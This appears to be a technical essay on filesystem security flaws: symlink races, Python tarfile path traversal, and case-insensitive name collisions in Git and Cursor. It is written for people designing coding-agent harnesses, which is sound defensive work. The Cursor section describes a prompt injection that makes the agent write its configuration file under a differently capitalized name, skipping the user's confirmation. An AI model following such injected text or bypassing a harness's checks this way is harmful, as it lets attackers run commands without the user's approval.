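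RaceGuard's design does not cover some cases. When a shell script runs another program, the shell may look for that program in many directories, which pushes the temporary file's name out of the seven slots. If a program opens `/tmp/backup.log` without first checking whether it exists, RaceGuard has no record of the name. RaceGuard shipped in Immunix, a Linux version sold by the company where its developers worked, but seven years later Tsafrir and colleagues still called kernels that prevent races an "academic exercise".

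### The Linux link restrictions

The approach that spread came from Openwall, a set of Linux security patches by a programmer known as Solar Designer. According to Cowan and colleagues, the patch stopped setuid programs owned by root from following symbolic links in sticky directories. It didn't try to detect races. They objected that some programs put temporary files elsewhere, and that the Courier mail server had a legitimate use for links in `/tmp`.

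Kees Cook, a developer who began this work on Ubuntu's security team, adapted the idea for the standard kernel, drawing also on another set of patches, grsecurity. Cook (2012), in *fs: add link restrictions*, introduced two settings. The current rules are in the Linux man-pages' *proc_sys_fs(5)*. With `protected_symlinks` on, the kernel follows a symbolic link only if at least one of these conditions holds:

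- the process following the link has the same user ID as the link's owner;
- the link is not in a sticky, world-writable directory;
- the link and its directory have the same owner.

Otherwise the call fails with a permission error, even for the superuser. On a typical system, where the superuser owns `/tmp`, the rule gives these results:

| Link | Program following it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's, in `/tmp` | the superuser's | refused |
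| Bob's, in `/tmp` | Ann's | refused |
| the superuser's, in `/tmp` | Ann's | followed |
| Ann's, in `/tmp` | Ann's | followed |
| anyone's, in Ann's project directory | Ann's | followed |

Hard links need a different rule because the kernel can't distinguish a suspicious hard link from any other name for the same inode. `protected_hardlinks` limits who may create one. A user must own the target file or hold a special privilege to act as its owner. Otherwise, the target must be a regular file that the user can read and write, and it must not be setuid or an executable that runs with its group's privileges. Ubuntu's *File handling* gives the example of a hard link in a user's home directory to `/etc/shadow`, the protected file of password data. A privileged program might open that link by mistake. The rule also stops a user from keeping a vulnerable setuid program under a second name after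 the administrator has replaced it.

### Objections before the merge

Developers had discussed restrictions of this kind since 1996. Critics usually objected that the restrictions violated POSIX, might break unknown programs, and were unnecessary if programmers used `mkstemp`. Cook replied that a program broken by the rule is easy to notice and fix, while a vulnerable program is not, and that people keep writing new programs with the same mistake.

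In *block cross-uid sticky symlinks*, Alan Cox (2010) objected that Cook's proposal violated POSIX, remarking that filling a computer with concrete would also do so and would be more secure. He proposed giving each user a private `/tmp` instead, which would leave Bob nowhere to put his link. Eric Biederman pointed out that Linux could already do this with mount namespaces, which give processes different views of the file tree. Cook (2010) replied that separating every user and service this way could not quickly be made to work in existing distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install). Cook (2010) later summed up the dispute as "perfect security" against "layered security".

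Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, disliked how invisible the rule was. In *symlink restrictions on sticky directories* (2011), he suggested instead giving a link created in a shared directory permissions that let only its creator use it, so that anyone listing the directory could see the restriction. Ian Jackson (2012), in *severity for bugs in ignoring TMP/TMPDIR?*, pointed out that the kernel rule protects faulty programs without detecting them, so they stay faulty for people whose kernels lack the rule.

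### What broke, and who turned the rules back on

According to the record of Cook's commit, the file system maintainer Al Viro merged the patch on July 29, 2012, and Linux 3.6 shipped with both rules on. In October Holger Kiehl reported that the hard link rule had broken AFD, a program for distributing files. Kiehl (2012) explained in *Enabling hardlink restrictions to the Linux VFS in 3.6 by default* that AFD created a hard link for each destination instead of copying the file, and reached 20,000 files per second in benchmarks. Read permission on the files had always been enough, but the new rule also required write permission.

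The next day Torvalds turned both rules off by default, although Kiehl's complaint concerned only hard links. Torvalds (2012) wrote, "We do not cause regressions that people notice in the kernel", and left the choice to distributions. A week later Ben Hutchings (2012) reversed the change for Debian in *Enable link security restrictions by default*. In a discussion among Fedora developers, Cook (2013) said that Ubuntu had used the restrictions for years and that they had "stopped quite a few exploits cold". Cook gave no count, and he was not a neutral source because he had written the patch.

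The kernel still leaves the rules off by default, according to the May 2025 manual page. Most people get them anyway because systemd, which starts and manages services on many distributions, has enabled them since version 199. Famulari (2021) lists Debian, Fedora, NixOS and openSUSE among the distributions that enable both, and Ubuntu uses them too. A machine with a custom kernel can still lack them if nothing in its configuration turns them on.

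### Effects on later reports

In March 2014 Debian's security team announced that it planned to treat any flaw that the link protection made harmless as a non-issue. Individual decisions followed the same reasoning:

- LinuxSecurity (2014) reproduces a Debian advisory that withdrew a faulty repair for a link attack on a PHP cleanup script and told users to rely on the kernel setting instead.
- Szabo (2016), in *Bug#840685*, accepted that a race he had reported in the start script of the Tomcat web server was not exploitable on a default Debian system.
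- Debian's *TEMP-0830660-09AE85* rates unsafe use of `/tmp` by an image-processing library as "unimportant", with the note "Neutralised by kernel hardening".

These decisions are good evidence that the rule blocks real flaws, since maintainers were willing to leave programs unrepaired because of it. They don't show how many attacks the rule prevented. They also make later counts hard to compare with the 450 entries of 2007, because a flaw that a distribution considers harmless may never reach a database.

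In a reply to Debian's announcement, Jakub Wilk (2014) wrote that links were not the only danger in `/tmp`, and often not the most interesting one. For instance, an attacker can create an ordinary file under the name a program expects and wait for the program to write data into it. Linux 4.19 added `protected_regular` to guard against this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/*, the setting blocks a call that would create a file in a sticky, world-writable directory if the name already belongs to another user's file, unless the directory's owner owns that file. *Enable regular file and FIFO protection* (Werkmeister, 2019) turned it on in systemd.

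The symbolic link rule also covers only the last component of a path name. Solar Designer confirmed in a test that the kernel still followed another user's link earlier in the path (Solar Designer and Cook, 2017, *symlink/hardlink/FIFO restrictions*). Tsafrir and colleagues describe a script, run by the superuser, that deletes old files from `/tmp`. An attacker replaces a subdirectory with a link to `/etc` just before the deletion, and the script deletes a file in `/etc` instead. The 2012 rule doesn't stop this because the link is in the middle of the path.

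### When the agent and the attacker share an account

Both link restrictions compare user IDs, so they help little when an agent's harness and everything around it run as Ann. If a downloaded package's install script creates a symbolic link in `/tmp`, Ann owns the link, and the kernel follows it when her agent writes to that name. The symbolic link rule doesn't apply in her project directory, and the hard link rule doesn't stop the script from linking to any file that Ann owns.

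Sessions can also interfere with each other by accident, without a symbolic link. An agent that needs a throwaway script often gives it an obvious fixed name, such as `/tmp/test.py`. If Ann runs two sessions at once, the second can overwrite the first one's script, and the first may then run the wrong code. `protected_regular` doesn't prevent this, because Ann owns the file.

Exclusive creation still works here because it depends on whether a name exists, not on who owns it. A harness could offer the model a tool that calls `mkstemp` and returns the new name. But this would protect only the file's creation, because the model would pass the name back as text in later calls. The model could also bypass the tool and write to `/tmp/test.py` through the shell.

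A private temporary directory for each session would also cover shell commands. A harness could use the mount namespaces that Biederman suggested in 2010 to mount this directory as `/tmp` for every command it runs. Two sessions could then both write `/tmp/test.py` and get separate files. If the agent ran a package's install script in the same session, though, the script would still share that directory.

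## Unpacking archives with Python's tarfile

Bob needed an account on the machine to plant a link in `/tmp`, but the author of an archive doesn't, because the archive carries its own path names and links. A tar file, the traditional Unix archive, contains a series of members. Each member has a name, a type, and metadata such as its owner and permissions. A member may be a file, a directory, a symbolic link, a hard link or a device. Extraction creates a file system entry for each member in turn.

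Python's standard library handles this format with the `tarfile` module. As Schulz explained in *Tarfile* (2022), the module joined the destination directory to each member's name and wrote the file there without checking the name.

Suppose Ann unpacks a downloaded archive in `/home/ann/project/data`. A member named `../notes.txt` lands one level up, in `/home/ann/project`. A member named `/home/ann/notes.txt` replaces the file at that path, because Python discards the extraction directory when it joins an absolute path to it. The archive can also contain a symbolic link named `docs` that points to `/srv/team`, followed by a file named `docs/plan.txt`. The file's name looks harmless, but the kernel follows the link and the file ends up in `/srv/team`.

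### A warning in the documentation

GCVE's *CVE-2001-1267* (2001) records an earlier path traversal flaw in GNU tar, the standard Linux archive program. On August 28, 2007, the maintainer of `tarfile` reported that the module checked neither path names nor link names, and attached a patch (Gustäbel (2007), in *[issue1044] tarfile insecure pathname extraction*). The `tarfile` flaw became CVE-2007-4559 in the public list of known vulnerabilities.

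Two days later Gustäbel decided that it was not a security issue after all. The module followed the POSIX rules for archives and path names, and he saw "no known or possible practical exploit". The only change was a warning in the documentation that extracting archives from untrusted sources might be dangerous. The decision was defensible, because a module that refused to restore unusual permissions and links to system directories would be a poor tool for backing up a Unix workstation.

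Debian also considered the flaw minor, and its *CVE-2007-4559* lists it as unfixed and "unimportant" in the Python versions of the time. Later assessments rated it more severe. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-4559* (2007), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 6.8 out of 10 on the older scoring system and 9.8 on a newer one.

### Fifteen years later

In 2022 researchers at the security company Trellix found the flaw while investigating something else and at first thought it was new. They showed that the exploit Gustäbel had considered impossible was practical. In Spyder, a programming environment for scientists, importing a crafted data file could replace part of Spyder's code with the attacker's, which ran the next time the user opened the program. Schulz reports that in most cases an attacker could use the ability to write a file to run code.

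Trellix also wrote a scanner that searched Python source code for unprotected calls to the extraction functions. SecurityWeek's *15-Year-Old Python Vulnerability Present in 350,000 Projects Resurrected* reports that the company, with GitHub's help, identified 2.87 million files that used `tarfile`, in nearly 590,000 repositories. The 350,000 in the headline is an extrapolation from an assumed vulnerability rate of 61 percent. TechRadar's *This ancient unpatched Python security flaw could leave thousands of projects vulnerable* reports that this rate came from a sample of 257 repositories and that an automated analysis gave 65 percent.

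An unprotected call is dangerous only if someone untrustworthy can supply the archive, and a scan of source code can't establish that. The number of exploitable projects was therefore lower than the number flagged, perhaps by a lot. The scan is still strong evidence that the warning didn't work, because most of the sampled projects used the function without a check fifteen years after the documentation began advising one.

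Trellix then tried to repair the projects one by one. ITPro's *Up to 350,000 open source projects vulnerable to 15-year-old Python bug* reports that nearly 62,000, about 18 percent of the estimated total, were patched through pull requests, or proposed code changes. In *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a January 2023 discussion among Python developers, one participant complained of "silly bugs" in the change he received. He added that Pygments, a source code highlighter, had rejected a change because the code was not security-sensitive and then received the same one again.

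Programmers in other languages had made the same mistake. In June 2018 the security company Snyk published the flaw under the name Zip Slip. Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* reports thousands of affected projects in JavaScript, Ruby, .NET, Go and especially Java. Java had no central library for unpacking archives, so programmers wrote or copied their own code. According to Snyk's *Behind the disclosure*, more than half of the first libraries Snyk examined did not check file names, though in some languages the flaw hardly existed.

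Python's `zipfile` module, which unpacks zip archives, already removed absolute paths and `..` components by default. Programmers with the same habits, who were just as unlikely to read warnings, were therefore much safer using `zipfile` than `tarfile`.

### The extraction filters

The fix came from Petr Viktorin of Red Hat, after a customer asked the company for one. In *PEP 706*, a formal proposal for changing Python, Viktorin (2023) argued that warnings in documentation are not enough and that a dangerous operation should look dangerous. `extractall()` looks harmless in a code review. The old documentation included advice to inspect archives first but no instructions for doing so, and Viktorin considered correct inspection too difficult to expect of programmers.

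Links make it hard to check all the names before extraction. An early member may be a link that redirects a later one, so the program has to predict how each member will change the disk. Gustäbel had once written code to track this. Viktorin respected the work but said in the January discussion that he would not want to maintain such code or claim that it was safe.

PEP 706 instead adds a filter that runs just before Python extracts each member, when the earlier members are already on disk. The filter can approve the member, change it, or refuse it by raising an error, which by default stops the extraction. Python provides three filters. With Ann's archive, they behave as follows:

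| Member | `fully_trusted` | `tar` | `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `../notes.txt` | written outside `data` | refused | refused |
| `/home/ann/notes.txt` | replaces Ann's file | written inside `data`, without the leading slash | written inside `data`, without the leading slash |
| link `docs` to `/srv/team` | created | created | refused |
| `docs/plan.txt`, if that link exists | written to `/srv/team` | refused | refused |
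| device file | allowed | allowed | refused |
| setuid permission | kept | removed | removed |

The `tar` filter roughly imitates GNU tar. The `data` filter is for archives that contain only data, and it also ignores the owner recorded in the archive.

Viktorin rejected an older idea, a separate class named `SafeTarFile`, because programmers who didn't know about the danger would have kept using the ordinary one. The default had to change, even though this would break some programs. Python 3.12 and 3.13 kept the old behavior but issued a warning. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, eighteen years after the first report, uses the `data` filter unless the programmer chooses another. Viktorin (2023), in *[3.11] gh-102950* also added the filters to Python 3.11, without the warning, so programmers who knew about them could use them earlier.

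### The checked path and the extracted path

On June 3, 2025, four months before the new default arrived, the Python project's security developer, Seth Larson, announced five flaws in `tarfile`. Coopersmith (2025) forwarded the announcement to a public security list in *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*.

| Flaw | Severity | What a crafted archive could do |
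|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4517 | critical | write files anywhere outside the destination, despite the `data` filter |
| CVE-2025-4330 | high | create links that point outside, and change some metadata |
| CVE-2025-4138 | high | create symbolic links outside the destination |
| CVE-2024-12718 | moderate | change timestamps or permissions of files outside |
| CVE-2025-4435 | high | have refused members extracted anyway, in a mode that should skip them |

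OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives the worst of these a score of 9.4 and calls it a "realpath overflow". To determine where extraction would write an archive member, the filter called Python's `os.path.realpath`, which follows links much as the C function does. The function had to tolerate missing path components because the file didn't exist yet, but its default mode also tolerated other errors. If the path became too long to process, the function stopped following links and returned the rest of the path unresolved. The filter compared this result with the destination directory and approved it. The extraction code then passed the original path to the kernel, which followed the remaining links to a different place.

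Python's developers fixed this with a new mode for `realpath` that tolerates missing files and reports every other error. `tarfile` now refuses a path that `realpath` can't fully resolve.

The fix for CVE-2025-4138 makes the filter rewrite each link's target in a standard form by editing the text of the path. Editing a path this way can change which file it leads to, as with Ann's `shared` link, so a legitimate link may occasionally lead somewhere else. This is acceptable here because Python writes the edited text into the new link, so the link on disk is the one the filter checked.

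Larson's announcement also included a few lines of code for people who could not upgrade. The code was supposed to reject links with `..` in their targets, but its first condition matched only hard links, so it skipped symbolic links. The project soon published a correction. Viktorin was right not to expect ordinary users to write this check, since Python's own security staff got it wrong in an emergency.

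### Repairs to the repair

More flaws in the filter followed in 2026. On June 4, Ulbrych (2026) announced CVE-2026-7774, which let links with empty or directory-like names redirect later members. On June 23, the project disclosed that its fix for CVE-2025-4330 was incomplete. The notice, which Coopersmith (2026) forwarded in *[CVE-2026-11940] Cpython*, describes a hard link entry that refers to a symbolic link stored deeper in the archive. Python checked the symbolic link at its original location but recreated it at the hard link's location.

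The location matters because a relative link starts from the directory that contains it. A link to `../notes.txt` leads to `/home/ann/project/notes.txt` when the link is in `/home/ann/project/docs`, but to `/home/ann/notes.txt`, outside the project, when it is in `/home/ann/project`. The filter had approved the link's text for the wrong location.

A week later, Viktorin (2026), in *[CVE-2026-4360] Tarfile.extract doesn't fully respect filter parameter*, reported a low-severity case in which files could keep an unexpected owner because Python didn't pass the filter along when extracting hard links. In August, another notice that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded, under the title *CPython*, described a flaw that created directories outside the destination. Some of these reports may reflect closer scrutiny of Python in general, since Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security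 Developer* (2026) reports that Python's CVEs tripled in a year.

The JavaScript library `tar-fs` has had similar flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-59343* (2025) describes a way to bypass the library's symbolic link check, which the maintainers fixed in September 2025. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-145489* (2026) lists another link-following flaw in the library, published on December 5, 2026.

These path flaws did not require an attacker to win a race. The archive stayed the same and no other process had to modify the disk, but the filter and the extraction code computed different destinations for the same member. A separate check is complete only if it exactly reproduces the kernel's path resolution and every fallback in the extraction code, and stays correct when either changes. This history doesn't prove that such a check is impossible, but the filter's developers missed cases even though it ran at the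 best possible time, with access to the real disk.

`tarfile` is also vulnerable to races. PEP 706 states that it offers no protection if someone alters the destination directory during extraction. Extraction code could prevent a member's name from leading outside the destination, even during a race, by opening each file relative to a descriptor for that directory and having the kernel refuse any path that leaves it. An archive could still leave behind a link to somewhere outside, because the kernel doesn't follow a link's target when it creates the link, so the `data` filter's refusal of such links would still be useful.

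Two programs can also read the same archive as having different contents. In *tar-codec*, Woodruff (2026) introduced a new tar parser for uv, a Python package installer, partly to reduce such differences. These differences matter if, for instance, a harness scans an archive with one program and lets the agent unpack it with another.

### Packages, downloads and patches

Installing a Python package from source involves unpacking a tar archive, but the filter adds little security there because the package can already run arbitrary code when the installer builds it. Larson's announcement makes this point, as does the discussion of *PEP 721*, which recommends the `data` filter for source packages. If Ann's agent installs a malicious package, only a sandbox limits the damage.

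The filter matters more for downloads that nobody intends to run, such as a data set or a folder of logs attached to a bug report. The agent may unpack one with `tar -xf data.tar`. A permission rule that checks the command has no basis for blocking it, because the only path in the command is inside the project and the members' names are in the archive. If the agent instead writes a Python script that calls `extractall()` without specifying a filter, Python 3.14 applies the `data` filter, while 3.13 treats the archive as fully trusted.

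A link can also cause harm after extraction. The `tar` filter blocks writes through the link `docs` but leaves the link in place. If the agent later edits `docs/plan.txt` with its ordinary file tool, it changes a file in `/srv/team`, unless the harness resolves the link and blocks the edit.

None of the filters prevents an archive from accidentally overwriting files inside the destination. If Ann's agent unpacks an archive containing a `README.md` directly into her project, that file can replace hers. PEP 706 recommends extracting into a new, empty directory, which avoids this and makes it easy to see what the archive contained. The recommendation is again only documentation, but a harness could enforce it by offering an unpacking tool that always creates a new directory.

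Patches raise the same problem as archives. A patch is a text file that lists changes to source code, with the name of the affected file above each group of changes, and whoever wrote the patch chose those names. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, tested open-source coding agents by generating attacks and running them against the real programs. In Roo-Code, they found that file names in a patch could lead outside the workspace, the directory where the agent should have made all its changes (CVE-2026-81837). A harness that checks only a tool's separate path argument would miss these names, because they are in the patch text. It has to extract every file name with the same parser that will apply the patch, and check each name by the rule it uses for the path argument.

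## File names that differ only in case: Git and Cursor

Python's extraction filters failed when they calculated a different destination from the one the kernel reached, usually because of links. On many computers, a path with no links or `..` can cause the same failure because the file system treats several spellings as the same name.

### Several spellings of one name

Suppose Ann copies her project to a Mac, and it contains a file named `notes.txt`. If she starts Python in that directory, she gets these results:

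```python
>>> "Notes.txt" == "notes.txt"
False
>>> os.path.samefile("Notes.txt", "notes.txt")
True
```

The names `notes.txt` and `Notes.txt` differ as text, but on a Mac, looking them up on the disk leads to the same inode. A program that protected `notes.txt` by comparing text would therefore let a request for `Notes.txt` through, and the Mac would open the protected file.

Unix file systems have traditionally distinguished capital letters from small ones, and Windows file systems have not. NTFS and APFS, the default file systems on Windows and macOS, keep the capitals a user typed but ignore them when looking up a name. They and their predecessors ignore other differences too:

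| Difference | Example | Where both spellings reach one file |
|---|---|---|
| letter case | `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` | NTFS, APFS, and the older Mac file system HFS+, by default |
| encoding of an accented letter | `é` as one character, or as `e` plus a separate accent | HFS+, APFS |
| invisible characters | a name with or without a zero-width character | HFS+ |
| short names, kept for old programs | `PROGRE~1.TXT` for `progress-report.txt` | NTFS and FAT32, if Windows has created a short name |
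| trailing periods and spaces | `notes.txt.` and `notes.txt` | Windows, depending on the version |

To ignore case, a file system uses lookup tables to convert each name to a common form, a process called case folding. It may also apply Unicode normalization, which gives characters with several possible encodings a single one. Basu, Sampson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unsafe at Any Copy* that folding turns both `floß` and `FLOSS` into `floss`, so three separate files on one disk can become a single file on another. The tables also differ between file systems. NTFS and APFS treat the Kelvin sign, a character for the unit of temperature, as a letter k, but ZFS by default does not.

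The correct rule for folding case can depend on the user's language. In Turkish, the lowercase form of `I` is a dotless `ı`. The essay *case insensitive file systems* (2019) argues that a file system can't fold case correctly for everyone, and that a standard rule would ignore Turkish.

A program can't infer from the operating system whether case matters either. Since 2019, Linux's ext4 file system has let individual directories ignore case, so case sensitivity may change partway through a path. Basu and colleagues quote Linus Torvalds's warning that such features often cause "actual and very subtle security issues".

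### Git's protected directory

The version control program Git keeps its records in a `.git` directory at the top of each project. This directory includes a configuration file and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as after a checkout (writing a project's files to disk). A repository downloaded from a stranger must not be able to place files there, so Git refused any path with a component spelled `.git`.

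In December 2014 the Git project announced that this check was inadequate (CVE-2014-9390). If a repository contained a file named `.Git/config`, the check found no match for `.git`, so Git wrote the file. On a Mac or Windows machine, this replaced `.git/config`. GCVE's *CVE-2014-9390* (2020) lists two other spellings that worked, the Windows short name `git~1` and names with invisible Unicode characters. The developers of Mercurial, a rival program, had discovered the problem, and Mercurial was also vulnerable. So were libraries that other software used to read Git repositories.

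Microsoft (2014) explained why letting an attacker overwrite a Git configuration file amounts to letting them run a program. The file can define aliases, which make almost any Git command do something else. The attacker only has to write a few lines of text, and Ann runs their command the next time she uses Git.

In *read-cache*, a note accompanying part of the fix, Schindelin (2014) wrote that Git had to respect "the filesystem's idea of when two paths are equal". Git could not always check this with the file system, because a repository may pass through a Linux server before it reaches a Mac. The developers therefore wrote the file systems' rules into Git. According to Git's list of changes, they added separate tests for letter case, HFS+ and NTFS, which Git runs when it adds a path name and when it checks a repository's stored data.

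The HFS+ and NTFS tests were optional because they forbid some names that are harmless on other filesystems. Git's documentation lists the HFS+ test as on by default only on Macs. To protect people who had not updated Git, GitHub began rejecting uploaded repositories that contained such names and scanned everything it already stored, according to its *Vulnerability announced*.

The NTFS test originally looked only for short names ending in `~1`, which was enough for `.git` because it is always the first entry in a fresh clone (a downloaded copy of a repository). Schindelin (2018), in *is_ntfs_dotgit*, pointed out that `.gitmodules`, which lists repositories nested inside the project, is not guaranteed to come first, so other files with similar names could take the lower numbers. Schindelin (2019), in *is_ntfs_dotgit(): only verify the leading segment*, then corrected how the test handled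 backslashes, which separate directories on Windows but are ordinary characters in a Linux file name.

### Two ordinary names that collide

All these tests compare a name with one that Git reserves, so they don't help when two ordinary names in a repository collide, as happened in CVE-2021-21300.

Basu and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a repository containing a directory named `A` and a symbolic link named `a`. These are separate entries on Linux, but only one of them can exist at a time on a disk that ignores case.

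Before Git writes a file, it checks that every directory in the path is a real directory and not a link. Git's note on the main fix, *checkout*, explains that Git stores the last path that passed so that it doesn't have to check it again. This is usually harmless, because Git writes all the files in one directory before moving on. But some files arrive late, such as large ones that the Git LFS extension downloads separately. In the example, Git creates the directory `A`, which passes the check, and then the link `a` replaces it. When a delayed file for `A` arrives, Git skips the check and writes through the link. If the link leads to Git's hooks directory, the file becomes a script that Git runs before the clone has finished.

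This is a TOCTOU flaw, but it doesn't require a race with another process. Git itself changes the directory between the check and the write, treating the two names as different.

According to GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced*, the flaw affected Git 2.15 and later, but only on case-insensitive file systems that support symbolic links. OSV's *CVE-2021-21300* adds that Git for Windows was vulnerable by default because it came with Git LFS configured. Git's *Sync with 2.29.3* lists the three changes that fixed the flaw. The developers corrected the checkout code and made Git discard its remembered answers both after running another command and before starting a new set of changes. Git doesn't need to know any folding rules for this fix to work, because it now checks the disk again.

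Case and symlinks caused trouble again in May 2024. GCVE's *Git's recursive clones on case-insensitive filesystems that support symlinks* (2024) describes how a repository with nested repositories could make Git write into a `.git` directory and run a hook during the clone, before the user could inspect anything. Another name mismatch, unrelated to case, followed in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones*, reports that Git could check an extremely long path under one name and write it under a shorter one because it truncated the number that recorded the path's length. Git 2.56.1 rejects such paths.

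### Copying files between file systems

Basu and colleagues tested how widespread this weakness was in programs that copy files. They generated small directory trees in which two entries had names that differed only in case, using different combinations of files, directories, links and devices. They then copied each tree from a case-sensitive file system to a case-insensitive one, while Linux's audit system recorded the names each program used and the inodes those names referred to. If a program created a file under one name and later used the same inode under another, the test reported a collision.

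| Program | Two files collide | Two directories collide | A file collides with a symbolic link to a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tar` | deletes the earlier file | merges them | replaces the link |
| `zip` | asks the user | merges them | asks the user |
| `cp`, given a directory | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| `cp`, given `directory/*` | overwrites the earlier file | merges them | follows the link and overwrites its target |
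| `rsync` | overwrites the earlier file | merges them | overwrites the link |
| Dropbox | renames one | renames one | renames one |

The two `cp` rows show different results from the same program. `cp -a src/ target` reports an error, but when the command is `cp -a src/* target`, the shell expands the `*` into separate names and `cp` overwrites files without a warning. An agent that writes its own shell commands could easily choose either form.

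Merging directories can also change their permissions. If a private directory `dir` collides with a directory `DIR` that everyone may enter, the merged directory can end up open to everyone. Collisions between hard links are even less predictable. In one test with `rsync`, a collision between two names left the wrong contents in a third file, whose own name didn't collide with any other.

The tests created collisions on purpose, so they show how programs respond to collisions, not how often they occur. But Basu and colleagues also examined 74,688 packages for Debian's installer, `dpkg`, and found 12,237 file names that would collide on a case-insensitive disk. `dpkg` keeps a database of installed files to stop one package from replacing another's files, but it compares names case-sensitively, so this protection fails on a case-insensitive disk.

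`rsync` already used some of the safest system calls available. It refused to follow links and opened files relative to a directory, but a name collision could still make it mistake a link for a real directory. Its maintainers replied that people should not use `rsync` with case-insensitive file systems, and the `dpkg` maintainers added a similar warning to their documentation. Warnings had done little to protect users of `tarfile`, and Basu and colleagues doubted that individual `rsync` users would follow the maintainers' advice.

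Collisions also happen by accident. In August 2023 a contributor to a project for the proof assistant Lean added a file named `test/Change.lean`, not realizing it would overwrite `test/change.lean` on case-insensitive systems. According to the Lean Prover Community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), a colleague got a Git warning that only one of the two files was on the disk. Git then blocked the colleague from switching branches because it treated the difference between the two files as an uncommitted change. The contributor renamed the file. An agent that got the same message might instead commit the supposed change, as Git suggests, which would record one file's contents under the other's name.

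### Cursor's configuration files

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, repeated Git's 2014 mistake in 2025. The editor asked the user to confirm before its agent changed certain configuration files. One of these is `.cursor/mcp.json`, which lists servers the agent can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) records that versions up to 1.6.23 compared the names of these files case-sensitively (CVE-2025-59944).

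Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the security company Lakera, was among those who reported the flaw. According to Lakera, if the agent asked to write the file with different capitalization in its name, Cursor treated it as an ordinary new file and skipped the confirmation. On a default Mac or Windows machine, the write went to the real configuration file, which Cursor then loaded.

Harnesses often let an agent edit project files freely but require approval before it runs a command. Configuration files undermine this safeguard because the editor acts on their contents. According to Lakera, an attacker could use them to register a server that runs at startup, add a build task that executes shell commands, or change the rules that guide the agent's later work. An agent with permission to write such a file can therefore cause a command to run without calling its shell tool.

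A prompt injection can supply the oddly capitalized name, which Ann would have no reason to type and a model would rarely produce by itself. Lakera gives the example of a connected MCP server whose output contains the attacker's instructions. The model copies the path name into a tool call, and the harness receives it as an ordinary request from its own model. The flaw has a score of 8.1 out of 10 in MITRE's record, but a CISA assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation at the time.

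Cursor's command-line agent had the same flaw in a separate check (CVE-2025-61593). MITRE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) describes how a prompt injection could change `.cursor/cli.json` in versions up to 1.7, the release that fixed the editor. When MITRE published both records on October 3, 2025, the developers had written the agent's fix but not yet released it.

Version 1.7 of the editor normalized path names and compared them without regard to case. A month later, two more records described ways around the protection:

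- According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-64107* (2025), Cursor recognized redundant components such as `./` when a path name used forward slashes but not when it used backslashes, which Windows also accepts.
- MITRE's *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (2025) reports that other peculiarities of NTFS names also bypassed the confirmation.

Cursor 2.0 fixed both. Schindelin's *path*, which Git's developers published in 2014, had described short names, trailing periods and trailing spaces, but nothing required the developers of a new product to read it.

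### Comparing the repairs

Normalizing names before comparing them is easy to add and works without access to the disk, but the programmer must list every rule that any user's file system applies. The dissertation *Your Name is My Name* describes a method for systematically generating variations in case and encoding, which developers could use to test a check. Such tests can't show that the list is complete, however.

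The programmer can at least choose which way to err. For a list of protected files, it is safer to treat too many names as equal. If a check ignores case on a Linux machine where `.Cursor` and `.cursor` are different directories, Ann only sees an unnecessary prompt. The same choice is dangerous for a list of permitted directories. If a harness checks whether a path name begins with a permitted directory and simply ignores case, permission for `/home/ann/project` also covers `/home/ann/Project`.

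The harness can avoid the list of rules by comparing the files themselves instead of their names. It can open the requested file without emptying it and, before writing anything, compare its device and inode numbers with those of each protected file. This catches every spelling of a protected file's name, as well as symbolic and hard links to the file. The harness must look up the protected files' numbers again each time, because many programs replace a file's inode when they save.

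The comparison fails if the protected file doesn't exist yet, which matters because adding a configuration file can be as harmful as changing one. A harness could create an empty configuration file in advance, so that every spelling resolves to an existing inode. Otherwise, it can identify the parent directory by its inode but has to compare the last component of the path as text.

Basu and colleagues considered checking an archive for collisions before unpacking it, but concluded that the check would be unreliable because the destination may already contain files and may fold names differently. They suggested a new `open` option, `O_EXCL_NAME`, which would refuse an existing file if its stored name differed from the requested one. A program could still replace `notes.txt` by requesting that exact name, but a request for `Notes.txt` would fail. Linux's common file system layer could not yet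 make this comparison when they proposed the option.

A harness can also keep control files where the agent cannot write. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59944* recommends restricting permissions on the `.cursor` directory as a workaround. Ordinary permissions are a weak barrier, since the agent runs under Ann's account and can use the shell to change them back. A sandbox that makes the directory read-only is stronger, because the kernel resolves the name before applying the restriction, so the spelling doesn't matter. Ann then has to make legitimate configuration changes herself.

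Protecting the directory from the agent still doesn't help if Ann downloads a repository that already contains a harmful configuration file. The harness could cover that case by asking for approval whenever it loads a new or changed configuration. Lakera draws a broader lesson, that protections should depend on why an agent touches a file as well as which file it touches. In Cursor's case, though, identifying the file correctly would have been enough to trigger the confirmation, and Cursor could have used the file system to do that.

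Ordinary project files need protection from accidents too. If Ann's agent tries to create `Config.py` on her Mac and the project already contains `config.py`, a tool that writes the file without checking will replace the old contents. A separate tool for creating files could use exclusive creation, which fails if the file system matches the new name to an existing file, even one spelled differently. The harness could then return the existing file's name to the model, which would have to choose another name or explicitly request an overwrite.

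## Container runtimes and opening files relative to a directory

Exclusive creation and inode comparison protect individual files. A harness also has to confine an agent's file tools to a directory, even while other programs are changing its contents. Container developers faced this problem for years before agent developers did, and their work led to a new Linux system call.

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of the machine, including a separate file tree. A container runtime is the program that sets up the container and manages it from the host machine. Suppose a container's files are in `/containers/web` on the host. For processes inside the container, that directory is `/`, so a link there to `/app/v2` leads to `/containers/web/app/v2`. If the runtime follows the same link from outside the container, it reaches the host's `/app/v2`.

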